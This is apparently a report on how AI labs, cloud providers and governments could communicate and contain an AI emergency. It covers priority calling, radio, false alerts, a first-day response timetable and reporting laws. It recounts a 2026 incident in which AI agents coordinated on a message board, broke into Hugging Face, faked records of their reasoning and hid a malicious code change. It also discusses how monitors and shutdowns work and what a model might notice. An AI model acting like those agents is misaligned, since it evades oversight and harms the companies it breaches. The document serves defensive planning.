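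Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) covers repairs. An organisation registers its most important circuits, and if they fail, the carrier must repair them before other customers' lines. The organisation must apply before a circuit fails, and CISA's *Requesting TSP*, an archived page from 2020, allows up to 30 days for assigning a code to each circuit.

All three services are open to some private companies. CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Eligibility* lists as eligible people in government, critical infrastructure industries and certain non-profit organisations, provided they do work that matters for national security or emergencies. Information technology and communications are among the 16 sectors that the US government counts as critical infrastructure, so a large cloud provider or telecoms operator should qualify easily. An AI lab has a reasonable case as part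 of the information technology sector, especially if it has agreed an emergency role with the government, but it would have to make that case itself.

CISA's *How to Enroll in Priority Telecommunications* describes a fairly simple application process. The company names a point of contact, and CISA reviews that person's application within five business days. The company can then enrol posts, such as a command centre, as well as named people, which suits a lab whose on-call engineer changes every week. Individuals can also get access through InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies, whose National Members Alliance offers its members both GETS and WPS free of charge.

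These priority calling services solve congestion, which an AI emergency could well cause. If banking or email fails for a day, the lead may struggle to get an ordinary call through to the provider. But a priority call crosses the same exchanges as any other call. An intruder inside the telephone company, as Salt Typhoon was, could record or divert it, and might even use the priority mark to pick out important callers. The PIN shows the network that a caller is entitled to priority, but it doesn't identify the caller to the person who answers.

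Under priority repair, if responders cut a link to contain a model, the carrier may mistake the cut for a fault and send a crew to restore the link first. The lab and provider should tell their carriers in advance how to distinguish a deliberate cut from a broken line, and who may ask for the link to be restored.

### Radio that avoids the telephone companies

High-frequency radio can cross a continent without a telephone company because the upper atmosphere bends its signals back to the ground hundreds or thousands of miles away. Conditions vary with the hour, the season and solar activity, so operators have to change frequency to suit them, and when conditions are bad they may get nothing through.

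CISA coordinates a network of such stations called SHARES, short for Shared Resources. Several hundred government bodies and companies take part, and together they have thousands of stations. Members use their own radios and operators, relay messages for one another and share a set of frequencies. They can send voice or slow email. Infrastructure companies may join if they have an emergency role and suitable equipment. A telecoms operator or cloud provider with sites in many states would be well suited to join. A lab with one office could reach the network through a nearby member.

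FEMA has its own high-frequency radio network connecting it with state emergency centres. It also runs the National Warning System, a dedicated telephone line that works like a conference call kept open around the clock among government warning points. Neither system is meant for companies. The warning line is fast and familiar to its users, but it runs over circuits leased from telephone companies, so it depends on those companies just as ordinary calls do.

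The military has gone furthest in making links that survive an attack. Its published descriptions include satellites that pass messages directly to one another, without a ground station, and aircraft that trail wires several miles long to reach submarines at very low frequencies. These links carry little data and are closed to companies, but a lab can apply the principle behind one military system. The US Air Force broadcasts coded orders by voice over high-frequency radio, where hobbyists around the world record them. The system's security depends on outsiders being unable to understand or forge an order, even though they can hear it.

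Most civilian radio lacks that protection. On the night of April 7, 2017, somebody set off all 156 of Dallas's emergency sirens by imitating the city's radio signal. The sirens sounded on and off for about an hour and a half, and thousands of people called 911. An AI system would need access to a transmitter to do the same, which is a real obstacle, but many radios now connect to computers it might reach.

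For a lab and its provider, the remedy is the numerical tag on a stop order, which works equally well over an open radio. Anyone listening will learn that the cut is coming, which may be acceptable if the provider can act within a minute or two. But the lead shouldn't use the same radio to discuss what the team will do next. Radio email needs an extra check because some services route messages through an internet server for the last part of delivery.

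| Service | What it provides | Who can use it | Against an adversary inside the telephone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GETS and WPS | Priority for landline and mobile calls | Government; infrastructure companies and some non-profits with an emergency role | No protection |
| TSP | Faster repair and installation of circuits | Organisations with a security or emergency role | No protection, though it can restore a cut line |
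| SHARES | Long-distance voice and slow data by radio | Government and infrastructure members with their own stations | Avoids the network, but others can listen and imitate |
| National Warning System | Open telephone line among warning points | Government | Little protection, since it uses leased telephone lines |
| Survivable military links | Short, coded orders | The military and senior officials | Strong protection, but closed to companies |

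### The British approach to priority calls

Britain gives responders priority on mobile networks through the Mobile Telecommunication Privileged Access Scheme. Enrolled callers in the United States can claim priority at any time, but in Britain police commanders first tell the networks that a major incident is under way, and the operators switch on the restrictions if congestion becomes serious. Eligible phones carry specially marked SIM cards. The scheme is meant for organisations with duties under Britain's civil emergencies law, such as police forces, hospitals, councils, utilities and telecoms operators, and for those that directly support them. An AI lab has no such duties, so it would probably need a sponsor that does.

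In the British method, priority starts only after somebody requests it, so the public does not lose network capacity in every minor incident. But the request is one more message that an adversary could block or forge.

A version of this problem occurred in London on July 7, 2005, when four suicide bombers attacked trains and a bus. The group coordinating the response decided not to restrict the mobile networks, partly because it wasn't clear that the right people had phones that would still work under the restrictions. The City of London Police separately asked the operator O2 to restrict its network around Aldgate, one of the bombed stations, and O2 did so for more than four hours. The London Assembly's 2006 review criticised the breakdown in coordination. Confirming that the request came from the police would not have been enough, because O2 would also have needed to check whether that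 force could overrule the coordinating group.

### September 11, 2001

The September 11 attacks tested both the equipment and the lines of authority. The damage in New York was the kind planners had expected. The collapse of the World Trade Center wrecked a large Verizon exchange next door, and some financial firms discovered that lines they had bought from different carriers ran through the same building. The city's emergency operations centre was also in the complex. Staff evacuated it that morning and later set up a replacement on a Hudson River pier.

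Officials reported that more than nine in ten GETS priority calls connected, while ordinary callers in New York and Washington often heard only a busy signal. Mobile phones had no national equivalent, and the government introduced WPS because of that experience.

The 9/11 Commission found worse communication problems among senior leaders. President Bush, who was in Florida and then on Air Force One, told the commission that he could not reach key officials for a time and that the line to Vice President Cheney kept cutting out. The Pentagon opened a conference call to manage the crisis, but operators had trouble adding the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was tracking the hijacked aircraft, because of equipment faults and because they couldn't find the right secure telephone numbers. The FAA official who joined at 10:17, 14 minutes after the last hijacked plane crashed, was not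 responsible for hijackings and had no access to the people who were.

Communication of the order to shoot down hijacked aircraft failed even more badly. Cheney gave the authorisation between about 10:10 and 10:15. Both he and Bush said that Bush had approved it in an earlier call. At 10:31 a general had it sent over the air defence command's instant messaging system. Officers in the regional centre received it but did not pass it to the fighter pilots over New York and Washington, because they weren't sure what the pilots should do with it. Other fighters took off from a base near Washington with permission to fire, which their commander had received through the Secret Service, outside the military chain of command. Bush and Cheney told the commission they hadn't known about those planes.

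No enemy interfered with any of these messages, and the message system worked. The officers who read the order apparently had no doubt that it was real, but they had no agreed meaning for it. A cloud provider's duty officer who is told to "shut it down" at 2 a.m. is in much the same position, so a lab has good reason to write down in advance exactly what each order means and practise it with the people who will carry it out. A second lesson is to have the person with the relevant knowledge on the call, using a phone number that somebody has recently tested.

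### Hawaii's missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. It told people to seek shelter and added, "This is not a drill." The warning was false, and the state's emergency management agency sent a correction to the same phones 38 minutes later.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telecoms, found that a night-shift supervisor had decided to run an unannounced drill as the day shift came on duty. Posing as an officer of the US military's Pacific Command, the supervisor played a recorded message over the phone. It began and ended with the word "exercise", but it contained the sentence "This is not a drill." One of the day staff told investigators that they had believed it was not a drill. That employee chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes when the software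 asked for confirmation, and nobody else had to approve the alert.

By 8:10, state officials had confirmed with Pacific Command that nobody had fired a missile, so they knew the alert was false for 35 of the 38 minutes. They cancelled the alert at 8:12, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already seen it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. Governor David Ige repeated it a few minutes later, and afterwards admitted he hadn't known his Twitter password. The agency had no procedure for a false alarm and no correction ready to send, so its managers had to decide what kind of message to issue, check with FEMA that it was suitable, and write it.

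All the technical checks had worked. The US alert system, which FEMA runs, accepts a warning only if the sending office's software has signed it with a valid digital certificate, then passes it to the mobile carriers and broadcasters. The Hawaiian agency was a genuine sender with the authority to warn of missiles, but its warning was untrue. A forger who controlled the agency's computer would have passed the same checks.

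Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied tweets from that morning and found that people first asked one another whether the alert was real. After the correction, many wrote that they no longer trusted the authorities or future alerts. The tweets are weak evidence of what the whole population thought, because people who tweet are not typical and those who were frightened or angry had more reason to post. But they do suggest that a false alarm can make a later true alert less useful.

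### Warning people who have reason to doubt

An AI emergency could lead people to trust false alerts and distrust real ones. An adversary might send a false alert to cause panic or to jam the telephone network when responders need it. It might also claim that a real alert is fake. This would be easier because it requires no access to the alert system, and people who have just seen a forged alert will be ready to believe the claim.

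Officials may not know the truth themselves. In November 2026, a week of outages grounded flights across the United States and disrupted banking and email. According to Newsroom America, Walkinshaw said that federal officials had shared no evidence of a cyberattack, and that many of the failures seemed to come from organisations rushing to patch flaws found by AI tools. In the first hour of such a week, the only honest announcement would be "we don't know the cause yet". It would also be hard to gain anything by faking that announcement, because it asks nobody to do anything.

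Emergency alerts are checked more strictly when they are issued than when they reach television providers and phones. In October 2014 a nationally syndicated radio show played a recording of an old test alert as part of a joke. Equipment at television providers in several states treated the tones as a real alert and interrupted customers' programmes, and the FCC later obtained a $1 million penalty from the broadcaster. In 2019 researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that a nearby transmitter could send a fake presidential alert to people's phones, because the phones had no way to verify it. Such a transmitter covers only a small area, so it could cause people to evacuate a stadium but not spread alarm across a whole country.

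Officials can make forgery harder by always sending a warning over two routes that share little infrastructure, such as mobile phones and broadcast radio. FEMA supports about 77 radio stations that have protected transmitters and their own generators, and together they can reach more than 90 percent of Americans. Local radio presenters are familiar to listeners and can telephone the emergency office with questions, although a familiar voice proves much less than it used to. The British government lists its current phone alerts on a public web page, where people can check a suspicious text message as long as the internet is working.

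An example with invented figures shows how much a second channel can help people identify genuine alerts. Suppose that half of all phone alerts are forged, that officials always use both phones and radio, and that the forger can also get onto the radio one time in ten. Out of 100 phone alerts, all 50 genuine ones and 5 of the 50 forgeries also appear on the radio. So 50 of the 55 alerts that appear on both are genuine, or about 91 percent.

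The adversary could exploit a rule that people should ignore any alert they can't find on the radio, because jamming the radio would make them ignore genuine alerts. If it jams the radio for 10 of the 50 genuine alerts, those 10 join the 45 forgeries that appear only on phones, and a phone-only alert then has an 18 percent chance of being real. That is too low to justify evacuating a hospital but high enough to justify staying indoors for an hour or unplugging a router.

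Advice to the public could follow the same logic as the provider's rule for stop orders. People would act on a single warning if it asks for something easy and reversible, but wait for a second source before doing anything dangerous or hard to undo. Officials would have to explain this before an emergency and promise that certain requests will never come by phone alert alone. These could include requests to move money, hand over a password or drive out of a city.

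Officials should also prepare their corrections in advance. Hawaii needed a correction template, a second person to approve live alerts, and a rule that whoever can send an alert can immediately withdraw it. Letting one person withdraw an alert is riskier in an AI emergency, because a forged "all clear" could do as much harm as a forged warning. An all-clear can usually wait ten minutes, so officials could require that two people approve it and that it be read on the radio as well as sent to phones. If officials can't trust any electronic channel, they can still send out police cars with loudspeakers and post printed notices on fire station doors. Both methods take hours, and the notices work only where residents know to look for them.

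## How should a lab run the first hours of its response?

An AI emergency would probably begin at a lab, with a few people on call and little evidence. Most official advice is written for intrusions by humans, and it often recommends patience. Waiting could be a serious mistake if the AI works faster than the people watching it.

### Watching an intruder or acting at once

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), joint advice from five countries' agencies, recommends collecting evidence first and then removing the intruder without warning it. It treats locking the intruder out immediately as a common mistake. If defenders block the intruder's servers, it can easily switch to others, and the defenders lose sight of it. Resetting the passwords they know it has stolen may not keep it out, because it probably has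 more. Either step also reveals that somebody has noticed, and the intruder may respond by hiding its tracks or doing more damage, such as setting off ransomware. The agencies also recommend keeping all discussion of the response off the affected network.

CISA gives similar advice in its playbooks. Defenders need to find as much of the intruder's activity as they can before they act, but CISA acknowledges that the intruder remains inside while they look. NIST is more wary of delay because an intruder under observation could gain more access or break into other systems. It also wants responders to consult their lawyers before diverting an intruder into a decoy system for study.

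The events of July 2026 offer some support for both views. Agents had a new message board within days of OpenAI's repairs to its package store, as the five agencies would expect after a partial fix. At Hugging Face, however, agents went from running code on one server to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. They eventually ran code on 41 servers of that type. The intrusion might have spread faster than a team could quietly map it during the first night.

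A simple comparison shows why speed matters so much. Let *s*₀ be the probability that acting now removes the adversary completely, and *s*₁ the probability after watching it for *t* hours. If the removal is incomplete, the adversary, now forewarned, does harm *H*. While people watch, it does harm at a rate of *r* per hour. Watching is the better choice when:

(*s*₁ − *s*₀) × *H* > *r* × *t*

Suppose *H* is $20 million and watching a human intruder for two weeks would raise the chance of complete removal from 40 percent (*s*₀) to 90 percent (*s*₁). Watching is then worth $10 million. If the intruder does $2,000 of harm an hour, two weeks cost about $670,000, so the defenders should wait. An AI system that does $1 million of harm an hour would cancel that benefit in ten hours. If the system spreads faster than the responders can trace it, *s*₁ is lower than *s*₀, and watching makes things worse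 however little harm the system does in the meantime. These figures are invented, but responders can ask whether they know a larger share of the adversary's footholds than they did an hour ago.

A lab that suspects its own model can also usually shut the model down, because the lab owns or rents the machines it runs on. Most victims of hacking can only cut off a human intruder's access, since the intruder is out of reach. A model that isn't running can't react to being discovered, so stopping every copy at the same moment removes most of the danger of tipping it off.

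The lab should therefore normally stop the system first and investigate afterwards. It should cut the network links or freeze the machines but leave the power on, because switching a machine off erases its memory. The clean-up should still follow the official advice on thoroughness, because what a stopped model leaves behind can still do harm. OpenAI found this on July 19, when agents running on another model used such leftovers to break back into its package store.

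| What responders know | Better course | How long to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The model has crossed a security boundary, and all known copies run on machines the lab or its provider controls | Stop every copy at once | Not at all |
| A copy may be running somewhere else | Line up the other organisations, then cut everything together | An hour at most |
| The model is behaving oddly in a sealed test, with no stolen passwords and no outside connection | Watch, with someone ready to stop it | Until the end of the shift or the first sign of escape |
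| A person is using the lab's accounts to break in | Stop any AI agents the person controls, then follow the usual advice | Days, if the harm is small |
| A hospital or other vital service depends on the model | Cut the model's access to tools and other systems, then move the service off it | Only as long as the handover takes |

The second case is the hardest, because stopping the copies at the lab may warn the one outside. If getting the other organisations ready takes more than an hour, the lab should probably stop the copies it can reach, since the outside copy can spread in the meantime.

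### A timetable for the first day

The lead will have been working for half an hour before sending the provider a stop order at 2:10 a.m. This timetable assumes the team has rehearsed, and a team that hasn't could easily take three times as long.

| Time | What happens | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 01:40 | A monitor reports that the model has used passwords nobody gave it. The on-call engineer calls the lead | Clean phone |
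| 01:50 | The lead declares an emergency and opens a paper log | Clean phone, notebook |
| 01:55 | Three more colleagues join, check the member list and agree on their jobs | Group on clean phones |
| 02:10 | The lead reads the stop order to the provider | Clean phone |
| 02:20 | The provider cuts the cluster's links while the engineer freezes every copy on the lab's own machines | Clean phone, isolated workstation |
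| 02:30 | The lead checks from outside that the cluster is unreachable. The engineer starts copying logs | Isolated storage |
| 03:00 | The team searches for copies it has missed, using a printed inventory | Paper |
| 04:00 | The lead and an executive decide which other companies may be in danger, and call them | Clean phone, printed numbers |
| 06:00 | The team writes a one-page assessment and hands over to rested colleagues | In person |
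| 08:30 | Managers tell all staff what has stopped and what not to discuss in the chat | In person or by phone |
| 12:00 | Engineers replace the stolen passwords and remove unauthorised accounts, all in one operation | Rebuilt machines |
| 18:00 | Someone from outside the team checks its main conclusions against the original logs | Isolated workstation |
| 02:00 the next day | An executive decides whether to extend the halt before the lead's 24-hour authority runs out | In person |

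### Who can declare an emergency and stop the model

Anyone on call should be able to declare an emergency without proof. CISA's playbook sets a useful standard, since it applies both when an agency has declared a major incident and when nobody has yet reasonably ruled one out. Under that standard, whoever wants to carry on as normal has to supply the evidence. A lab should also promise in writing that nobody will be penalized for raising an alarm in good faith, because an engineer who fears losing a bonus will want to be very sure before speaking up.

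NIST suggests naming a lead for each incident. The lead needs to keep track of people and decisions, and someone absorbed in reading logs will do that badly. The first group at the lab should therefore have at least five members: the lead, an engineer who can stop the model, a researcher who knows how it behaves, an executive, and someone to write everything down. The executive deals with the consequences, but the lead shouldn't need the executive's permission to halt a model.

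The power to halt is of little use if it depends on a compromised login. CISA advises security teams to work from specially protected computers and to run their own systems separately from the rest of the organisation's. The engineer at the lab would need such a computer and an account that doesn't go through the identity provider, and should use them to stop a harmless test model about once a month.

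To stop a model, a lab must find every version of it, which took OpenAI ten days. Responders began ending the ExploitGym runs on July 19. By July 23 the company believed it had shut down all work involving that family of research models and had locked away their weights, the files of numbers that make up a model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down one more saved version after finding it still running with little traffic. Nothing suggests that this version did any harm, but in a worse incident a missed version might. The printed inventory should therefore list every version of each model, including those used in experiments, with its location and the name of someone who can stop it.

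### Leaving the chat quietly

The model might notice if the security team goes quiet at two in the afternoon, though nobody will at two in the morning. During the day, the lead can call colleagues one at a time and ask each to finish any open conversation before leaving the chat. Frequent drills also make the silence less informative. If the team moves to clean phones once a month for practice and once a year for a real emergency, and the two look the same from the chat, then any move the model sees has a 1 in 13 chance of being a real emergency. With weekly drills the chance is 1 in 53.

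Until the model has stopped, the responders should write nothing about it on the old channels. They can still answer routine messages truthfully. A decoy message, such as a note that the alert was a false alarm, might gain a few minutes, but colleagues would read it too, and one of them may restart a system because of it. It would also leave a false statement in the company's records.

Routine actions can reveal the response even if nobody discusses it. CISA warns responders not to email the users of compromised machines or upload suspicious files to public analysis sites. At a lab, they should also avoid looking up the shutdown procedure on the company's internal website or asking an AI assistant about the alert. NIST suggests that organisations consider having software open a ticket automatically for certain alerts, but if an assistant built on the suspect model helps to sort those tickets,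 the model may receive the alert before the lead does. Alerts about AI systems should therefore go to a separate queue that no AI agent can read.

### When to tell more people

Every extra person makes a leak more likely, so there is good reason to keep the group small until the model has stopped. But secrecy can also keep information from people who need it. At OpenAI, the employees who knew about the message board in May and June did not include the leaders who needed to know about it in July. NIST distinguishes between escalating an incident, which usually means giving it more people or time, and elevating it, which means involving more senior managers. A lab could let the lead decide when to escalate but make elevation automatic, so that an executive learns of every declared emergency within 15 minutes.

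Once the model has stopped, secrecy matters less, and the lab can learn more by asking other teams what they have seen. Somebody may have noticed the same behaviour weeks earlier and thought little of it. Staff will also find that a system they use has disappeared and start discussing it in the chat. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that some users try to fix such problems themselves and make them worse. A short talk by each manager can prevent much of this. It should cover what has stopped, why nobody should restart it, and which room to go to with information.

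Outsiders may have the best information. NIST recommends giving them a way to report incidents, giving the example of a caller who claims that one of the organisation's systems is attacking them. Hugging Face would have been such a caller in July if it had known whose agents it was dealing with. The lab should publish a telephone number for these reports and have a person answer it at all hours, because an AI system with access to a shared inbox could delete a complaint about itself.

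### Keeping a record the model can't change

The note-taker writes in ink in a bound notebook with numbered pages. Each entry gives the time, the decision, who made it and the evidence they had. It helps to separate observations, such as "the cluster sent 40 gigabytes to an unknown address", from interpretations, such as "the model is copying itself", because the interpretations may turn out to be wrong. The note-taker also records objections, since they may turn out to be right. NIST warns that such records can contain sensitive details, including flaws that an intruder could use, so somebody has to guard the notebook, often the incident lead.

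The lab needs to act faster to preserve computer records. Wijk and colleagues based much of their investigation on a copy of the agents' message board that OpenAI made on July 20. Agents had broken back in on July 19 and could have edited or deleted messages relatively easily. The investigators think this is unlikely but can't rule it out. A copy made a few days earlier would have settled the matter. The lab can avoid this problem by continuously sending its most important logs to storage that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones, under an account that no AI agent can use.

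### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new process relies heavily on software that reads a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of trouble. OpenAI had mainly used such monitors on its internal coding agents and is now extending them to training and testing. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the software detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page people at any hour, and those people may end the experiment.

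They then have another 30 minutes to decide. If they can't conclusively show by then that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The slowest acceptable pause would come an hour after the alert. At the average pace Hugging Face recorded, agents could take about 300 actions in that time. An hour would be a great improvement on the five and a half hours it took on July 19.

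The new rule would also have changed the decision on June 27 to let the evaluation continue, because a real alert is now enough reason to pause. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an incident that has already been studied is easier to catch than a new one. These monitors also depend on an accurate record of the model's reasoning and actions, and in July agents worked hard to fake theirs.

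OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page within a short time. This default would protect against an adversary that can block messages to the people on call. The company is also developing a list of behaviours that trigger escalation, such as agents coordinating across separate runs without permission. It promises to settle who will decide on pauses, isolation, containment, notices to affected companies and restarts, but it hasn't published the names or positions.

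The plan's incident response section does not mention what staff should do if their own email or chat is compromised. This gap is surprising because OpenAI describes in the same report how its agents took credentials for another company's messaging platform.

### What other labs publish

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to "developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The version in force since July 8, 2026 has main chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. Google DeepMind (2026) describes using trusted AI systems to supervise its agents and running drills to test its defences. xAI's August 2025 risk framework mentions loss of control by name, and the steps it lists include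 alerting law enforcement and temporarily shutting down the system.

Commitments this general don't show whether a lab has planned for compromised staff channels. A lab has good reason to keep the details of its plan private, because a model trained on public web pages could learn them. But it could safely publish that a separate channel exists, when it was last tested and how long the team took to assemble. An outside auditor could check the rest using paper copies.

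### Should responders use AI?

The main reason to use AI in the response is the volume of evidence. In July, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It reports that AI agents helped its staff reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys within hours, work that would usually take days. The company's first warning of the attack also came from AI software that sorts security alerts. A team that refused all AI help might have learned of the intrusion later and understood it more slowly.

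Hugging Face had more trouble than it expected getting a model to do the work. It first tried hosted models, which run on their developers' servers, but they blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Running it in-house kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hosted models can also become unavailable. US export controls had taken Fable 5 offline for 18 days in June, according to Tom's Hardware.

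Wijk and colleagues faced a much larger task. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts were about as long as 10,000 novels, and the three investigators had six days on site. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, after OpenAI switched off the filters that had initially interfered. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack.

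These assistants made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. For example, one assistant described a malicious change that an agent had proposed to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent's own description of the change was deceptive. A second assistant, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents had planned the attack.

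Wijk and colleagues found no case of an assistant lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. They think a reasonable human with enough time would have avoided most of the assistants' errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. Albergotti concludes from their experience that using AI to counter AI "came up short". That is too harsh a judgment of the investigation, since the alternative was to leave most of the transcripts unread. It is fairer for emergencies, when responders have no time to discover that a summary was wrong.

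How much help responders should accept from an AI system depends on the task. Using one to search logs for a stolen password saves hours, and a person can check each result in seconds. But if the system advises on whether the suspect model is dangerous, nobody can quickly check its answer, and the system may share the suspect model's faults. Only people who have looked at some of the original evidence should decide whether to stop or restart a model.

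Several precautions would further reduce the risk of the safer uses. The assistant should come from a different developer than the suspect model, which makes shared faults less likely. It should run on isolated machines, with a read-only copy of the logs and no way to send messages. The lab has to choose and test it before an incident, as Hugging Face recommends. Responders shouldn't tell it their plans, because it can read a log without knowing them. They should also remember that the logs may contain text written to persuade an AI reader, like the assignments that agents posted for one another in July.

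Isolation makes the work slower. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens (fragments of words) per minute. A few machines in a locked room could process only a small fraction of that, so responders would have to decide which logs to read first. They could reasonably start with the rented cluster's network traffic and login records.

The assistant should give the exact location of the evidence for each claim so that a person can check it. Responders can also plant a few known attack commands in the logs and see whether the assistant finds them. Checking a random sample is useful but can miss a serious mistake. If people read 100 randomly chosen entries that the assistant called harmless and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that it is wrong about fewer than 3 percent of such entries. In a log of 17,000 events, 3 percent is 510, and one of those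 could be the command that created a new administrator account. People should therefore personally read every entry that involves new accounts, changed permissions or outgoing connections, even if the assistant marked it harmless.

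## How would labs, operators and governments reach one another?

At 4 a.m. in the lab's timetable, the lead and an executive begin calling other companies that may be in danger. The lab can rehearse almost everything before these calls with its own staff and its cloud provider. After that, it depends on people who may never have heard of it. They have to answer at night, believe what they hear and know what they are allowed to do. They also need more than a working connection. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch for days before realising that they were investigating the same attack.

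### Who needs whose number

The lab's printed card needs at least seven kinds of entry.

| Whom the lab calls | Why | Usual route | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival lab | To ask whether it has seen the same behaviour, or to have it block stolen accounts | Personal contacts, or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Staff hesitate to tell a competitor about a failure |
| Its cloud provider | To cut off a cluster and keep the evidence | The provider's operations centre, under a contract | Ordinary support staff can't verify a stop order |
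| A telecoms operator | To block traffic to a server the lab doesn't control | The operator's control room, often through the cloud provider | The operator has no contract with the lab and may want a legal order |
| A power operator | To warn that agents may have reached its systems | The cyber agency, or the industry's information-sharing centre | The lab may not know which company to warn |
| The national AI institute | To explain what the model can do | Staff who have tested the lab's models | The institute may have nobody on duty at night |
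| The national cyber agency | To warn other victims and pass on technical evidence | A public reporting line or form | The report waits in a queue |
| The government's crisis centre | To involve ministers, police or the armed forces | The cyber agency or the police | The duty officers have never heard of the lab |

Operators also need to be able to call labs. A power company that finds an unfamiliar agent in its network needs to reach the lab that runs it, if it can work out which lab that is.

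Exchanging keys takes more work than exchanging phone numbers. Suppose 23 organisations need to authenticate one another: six labs, four cloud providers, five telecoms operators, five power companies and three government bodies. Giving every pair its own sheet of one-time keys would take 23 × 22 ÷ 2, or 253, deliveries. If each organisation instead shared keys with one central desk, 23 deliveries would be enough, but all of them would depend on that desk. Two desks in different cities, with separate staff and systems, would take 46 deliveries and remove that single point of failure. A lab and its main cloud provider should still keep a direct link, because relaying a stop order through a desk wastes minutes.

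### What the reporting laws provide

Labs may lack a reliable government contact, even though several jurisdictions have passed laws that require them to report serious incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. The recipient would have had little reason to trust the email, since a fraudster might also send an unexpected warning in the name of a famous company.

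No US federal law clearly requires such reports, according to Fischer and Presta. The main duties come from three states and the EU.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient and method | Verified emergency contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | A "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services, through its reporting mechanism; the 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority is appropriate | None specified |
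| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A written statement to the state | None specified |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A report to the state | No sign of one |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | A "serious incident", such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; under the code, two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach | A report to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None specified |

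*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU's limits of two and five days come from a voluntary code, which developers can use to show that they comply with the act. All four systems rely on a report, and none appears to require the authority to give labs a phone number that is staffed at night or a way to verify who answers. California is best placed to provide these because its Office of Emergency Services already runs a 24-hour warning centre that takes calls about chemical spills and other disasters, but the law doesn't link AI reports to that centre.

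Deadlines of several days are more useful for oversight than for live coordination. The agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Even if a 72-hour deadline had run from their first command, the report could have arrived after they had finished. A regulator that wants an accurate account has good reason to allow that long, because engineers who are still containing a model will fill in a form badly. But the people who might help with containment need a two-minute call in the first hour.

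The triggers also come late, because the definition in the state laws mostly depends on somebody dying or getting hurt, and coordination is most valuable before that. Fischer and Presta find that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition. In Europe, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It remains unclear whether the AI Act required a report.

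A legislature could fix much of this at little expense by requiring each authority to name a duty desk, exchange cryptographic keys with every large developer and test the line monthly. Until then, a lab should arrange the contact itself and file the legally required report separately.

### Proposals for national coordination

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a lower threshold for what counts as one. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system doesn't pose an unacceptable threat, with evidence for each claim. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims. For example, if one claim is that the model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and an amateur uses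 it to do so, that is an incident even if nobody was harmed. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. The agency could then coordinate an emergency containment, investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

Ortega bases this on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. The trigger works much better for early warning than one that requires injuries. But the proposal covers only systems that a developer has released to the public, and most of the agents in the July attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Ortega notes that developers could write such cases for internal use too, which now looks like the more urgent part of the idea.

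Government-led containment could also slow the response. If the lead at the lab had to wait for an official before calling the cloud provider, the model might have an extra hour to act. The agency would help most where the lab has no power, such as when a copy of the model is running on the servers of a company that has never dealt with the lab.

In 2025, Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. They also recommended that governments set up disclosure channels and protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. These channels would help in emergencies as well as disputes, because an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a warning needs a way to reach the government without using company email, which the managers control and the model may be reading.

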